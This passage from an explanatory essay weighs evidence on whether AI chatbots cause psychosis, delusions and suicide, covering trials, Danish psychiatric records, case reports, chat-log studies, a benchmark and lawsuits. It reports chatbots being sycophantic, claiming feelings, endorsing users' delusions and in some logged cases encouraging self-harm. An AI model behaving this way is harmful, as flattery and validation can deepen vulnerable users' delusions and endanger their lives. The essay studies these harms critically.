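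Chatbots can also help. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. Part of that gain may have come from simply getting attention, which people on a waiting list don't get. The developers also built that chatbot for therapy, so its success is weak evidence of how a general chatbot affects someone who uses it alone for hours.

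### A harm too rare for a trial

Kirk and colleagues gave participants in their trial a button to report harm, but the participants used it only for technical problems. Newspapers were meanwhile reporting hospital admissions and deaths, and both the trial and the newspapers could be right.

Imagine that chatbots severely harm one user in 1,000. A trial with 500 people in its chatbot arm would expect half a case, and its chance of seeing none at all would be:

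0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

Among a billion users, a risk of one in 1,000 would mean a million people severely harmed. Kirk and colleagues' trial was larger, with 1,996 people who had at least one conversation. If none of them came to harm, the trial would rule out only rates above about one in 670, with 95% confidence. Even that holds only if a harmed person would press the button, and someone who believes the chatbot has chosen him for a mission may see nothing to report.

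Averages also hide rare harms. If one person in 1,000 suffered a catastrophic fall of three standard deviations in emotional health and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.003 standard deviations, well within Kirk and colleagues' range of −0.05 to 0.05.

If a trial recorded a case, researchers would still have to show that the chatbot caused it, because some people fall ill in any month without using one. If one person in 1,000 would become severely ill without a chatbot and two in 1,000 with one, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to let participants use the chatbot as heavily as the people in the news reports did. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

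An AI company could run a large enough comparison by giving a less sycophantic model to a random half of its users first. With ten million people in each half and 0.07% flagged in a week, each half would have about 7,000 flagged users. The two counts would typically differ by about 120 by chance, so the company could detect a reduction of around 4%. It would learn which model was safer, but not what would happen to the same people with no chatbot. It would also have to check that the new model had improved people's state of mind and not just changed what they typed.

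### Psychiatric records and single cases

Clinicians see people whom a trial would probably miss. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the records of 53,974 patients who had used one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. Of more than ten million notes, 181 contained "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or one of twenty variant spellings. Two reviewers judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The most common problems were delusions, in 11 patients, and suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in six. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to talk through their problems.

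The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, the same as OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, but the match is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in one week, whatever the cause. The Danish figure covers people already in psychiatric care over almost three years, and includes only those whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they probably missed many cases. But a note that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT doesn't show that she would have been well without it, since people had delusions about radio and television too.

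Aarhus University's *New research* quotes one of the psychiatrists, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That is sensible as advice, because a patient with schizophrenia loses little by being careful, but the records alone do not show that chatbots cause harm.

Case reports describe fewer people in more detail, and the order of events can rule out some explanations. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who entered treatment believing that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks on medication he had improved little, and his parents reported that he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Those evenings probably didn't start his illness, but they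 may have helped keep it going. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors likewise regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues reported a case in 2025 that comes closer to testing whether chatbots can cause psychosis. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with medication. Three months later, after more long sessions with chatbots, she became psychotic again. When a symptom goes away after a patient stops taking a drug and returns when they resume it, doctors take this as good evidence that the drug is responsible. But the woman had also stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted a prescription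 stimulant, and either change could bring on psychosis without a chatbot.

### Chat logs and testimony

Chat logs record what a chatbot told someone who later came to harm, without relying on memory. Moore and colleagues obtained the logs of 19 people, containing 391,562 messages, and had a language model label the messages with 28 codes. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of theirs, and in 21.2% they implied they had feelings or consciousness. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged the users or pointed them to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

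After a message that expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have talked longer and also become affectionate. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they found only correlations. The language model's labels also matched those of human readers only moderately well.

A more basic problem is that the study has no comparison group. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, and they had no logs from heavy users who stayed well. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots take the user's side far more often than people do, even in ordinary conversations. If users who stay well get as much flattery as the 19 did, flattery alone can't explain why the 19 became deluded, though it might still be dangerous for people like them.

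Some of the same researchers have turned such logs into a benchmark, *DelusionEval* (2026). They built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, then tested how newer chatbots continued them. The newer chatbots still showed the behaviours linked to the spirals. Developers can use the benchmark to compare models, but each test starts partway through a dangerous conversation, so it can't measure how often users reach that point.

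*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports to the Human Line Project, a support group. About half came from the people affected and the rest from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians found delusions in 102 of the reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. More than half of the 185 reports mentioned isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and four described a death by suicide.

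The questions people answered affected these totals. Reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis in 55% of cases when people wrote about themselves and 9% when somebody else wrote about them, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses. The 55% is therefore probably closer to the truth than the overall figure of 32%, which would suggest that most of those harmed had been healthy. Relatives and friends reported loss of insight (not recognising that one is ill) much more often than people writing about themselves, as one would expect, because someone without insight can't report lacking it.

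*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most frequently reported outcome, but only 11 of the 185 reports to the support group mentioned suicidal thoughts. Reporters are more likely to cover a death than a delusion that passed, while the group's form for relatives listed delusions and psychosis as types of harm but not suicidal thoughts. So neither collection can show which outcome is more common.

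The agreement between the logs and the testimony is also weaker support than it seems. The Human Line Project supplied some of Moore and colleagues' logs, so the two studies may describe some of the same people. The project's chief executive is an author of Morrin and colleagues' paper, and two of its other authors have received research funding from OpenAI for separate work.

### The proposed pathway

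Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability and way of using a chatbot combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors to produce delusions. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* adds that the danger builds over days or weeks, as the user loses sleep and withdraws from other people. In a case combining both accounts, a man who is lonely or has been ill before might tell a chatbot an odd idea and have it agree. He might then talk to it more, sleep less and stop seeing the friends who would have doubted him, until the idea becomes a delusion.

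The length of a conversation could matter because repeated agreement can greatly raise a user's confidence. Suppose a user gives his idea a 1% chance of being true. He assumes that the chatbot would agree with a true idea 90% of the time and with a false one 50% of the time, so each agreement multiplies his odds by 1.8. If the chatbot always agrees and he counts every agreement as fresh evidence, ten agreements raise his estimate from 1% to 78%. In a 2026 simulation, Kartik Chandra and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot could make even an ideally rational user increasingly confident in this way. People at risk of psychosis may not reason like this, so the simulation shows only that the process is possible.

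The links differ greatly in how well researchers have tested them.

| Link in the pathway | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Validation makes people surer they are right | Trials | The trials concerned quarrels, not delusions |
| Chatbots validate delusions | Chat logs, case reports | No logs from heavy users who stayed well |
| A warm chatbot makes people want more of it | Trial | Sessions lasted only minutes |
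| Long use leads to isolation | Correlation within a trial, testimony | People chose how long to use it |
| Long use costs people sleep | Testimony, case reports | Nobody measured their sleep |
| Lost sleep makes paranoia worse | Trial without chatbots | The participants were students with insomnia |
| Earlier illness raises the risk | Records, case reports, testimony | No comparison with similar patients who don't use chatbots |

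The evidence that lost sleep worsens paranoia comes from a trial of online insomnia treatment with 3,755 British students, which Daniel Freeman and colleagues reported in 2017. The treated students slept better and had less paranoia and fewer hallucinations. Only 16% of reports to the Human Line Project mentioned lost sleep, but a report that doesn't mention it isn't evidence that the person slept well.

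No study has followed people along the whole pathway. Strong evidence for separate links doesn't guarantee that they occur in the same people, because those most swayed by flattery may not be those who lose sleep.

### Difference and mechanism

Can a partly tested pathway establish a cause? The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the outcome and evidence of a mechanism by which it does so. Without evidence of a mechanism, the difference might come from some hidden third factor. Even if there is a mechanism, it might be too weak to matter, or another process might cancel it out.

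Supporters and critics both cite the case of Ignaz Semmelweis. In 1847 he had the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the yearly death rate among mothers fell from about 11% to just over 1%. Many colleagues were not persuaded, partly because he could not convincingly explain how hands could carry the disease. Doctors accepted the practice once germ theory provided an explanation. Supporters say this shows that doctors do ask for mechanisms. Critics answer that his colleagues were wrong to wait, and that mothers died because they did.

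The philosopher Jeremy Howick also objects that plausible mechanisms often mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. This is a strong reason not to rely on a mechanism alone, but Russo and Williamson also reject doing that. Their thesis has more trouble with treatments that show a clear benefit in a large, careful trial but that nobody can explain, since doctors accept such treatments and seem right to. Defenders such as Phyllis Illari reply that the thesis concerns what the evidence is about, not which method produced it, so one good trial can supply both kinds of evidence.

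The claim that warm chatbots increase attachment does well by this standard. Kirk and colleagues found a difference between randomly assigned groups, and the distinction between wanting and liking offers at least the outline of a mechanism. The claim that chatbots cause psychosis has a plausible mechanism with several weak links, but there is hardly any evidence that chatbot use makes a difference. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that the published cases can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

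The philosophical dispute therefore matters less here than it might, because both sides would find the evidence incomplete. A follower of Russo and Williamson would say that half of it is missing, and Howick would say that the missing half is the more important one.

In the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that said when the harm began, it was mostly between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made its GPT-4o model too sycophantic, and it also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The timing is consistent with these changes contributing to the harm, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the update alone can hardly explain six months of cases. The dates could also reflect growth in the number of users, or the fact that the group began collecting reports in August, when people would mostly have written about recent events. Hospital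 admissions for first episodes of psychosis would be a better test of whether chatbots cause harm, because hospitals recorded them before anyone suspected chatbots. If admissions rose earlier in places where people took up chatbots earlier, that would be hard to explain in other ways.

A suspected cause may be real even if it hasn't been proven. A company doesn't need proof before it makes its chatbot less sycophantic, because the change has little downside if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

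### Causation in the lawsuits

Families have sued chatbot companies without waiting for population studies. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November. According to Moore and colleagues, these included allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide.

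American courts that hear claims about toxic products usually ask both whether the product can cause this kind of harm and whether it did so in the claimant's case. The claimant has to show that each is more likely than not. Where the only evidence is statistical, some courts look for at least a doubling of the risk. If a product raises the rate of an illness from 10 to 15 cases per 100,000 users, then 5 of every 15 ill users owe their illness to it, a probability of one in three for any one of them. If the rate rises to 25, the probability is 15 in 25, or 60%, and the claimant could win. In general, when the product multiplies the risk by RR:

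probability that the product caused the illness = (RR − 1) / RR

This formula is too strict when the product brings forward an illness that would have come later anyway, because such cases don't add to the eventual number of cases. Nobody can apply the formula to chatbots yet, because nobody knows whether they raise the risk of suicide or psychosis, or by what factor.

Unlike most people harmed by a chemical, the families have a record of the product's effect as it unfolded. A chat log may show that a user talked about asking his mother for help, and how the chatbot replied. A jury can use the log to judge a single case without a population study, much as an accident investigator would. But the jury still has to imagine what the user would have done without the chatbot, and the two sides read the same log differently on that point. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, OpenAI denied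 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had shown signs of suicide risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and drew him away from his family.

A researcher who compares groups must rule out an earlier illness as a rival explanation for harm, but in court a defendant is generally liable for harm to a vulnerable person even if a healthier one would have been unhurt. In California, where the Raines sued, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it need not have been the only one. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's past would therefore help the company most if it showed that he would have died anyway, and much less if it showed only that he was already at risk.

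In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims against Character.AI and Google go ahead, deciding only that her allegations, if true, were enough for a trial. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury ruled on whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.
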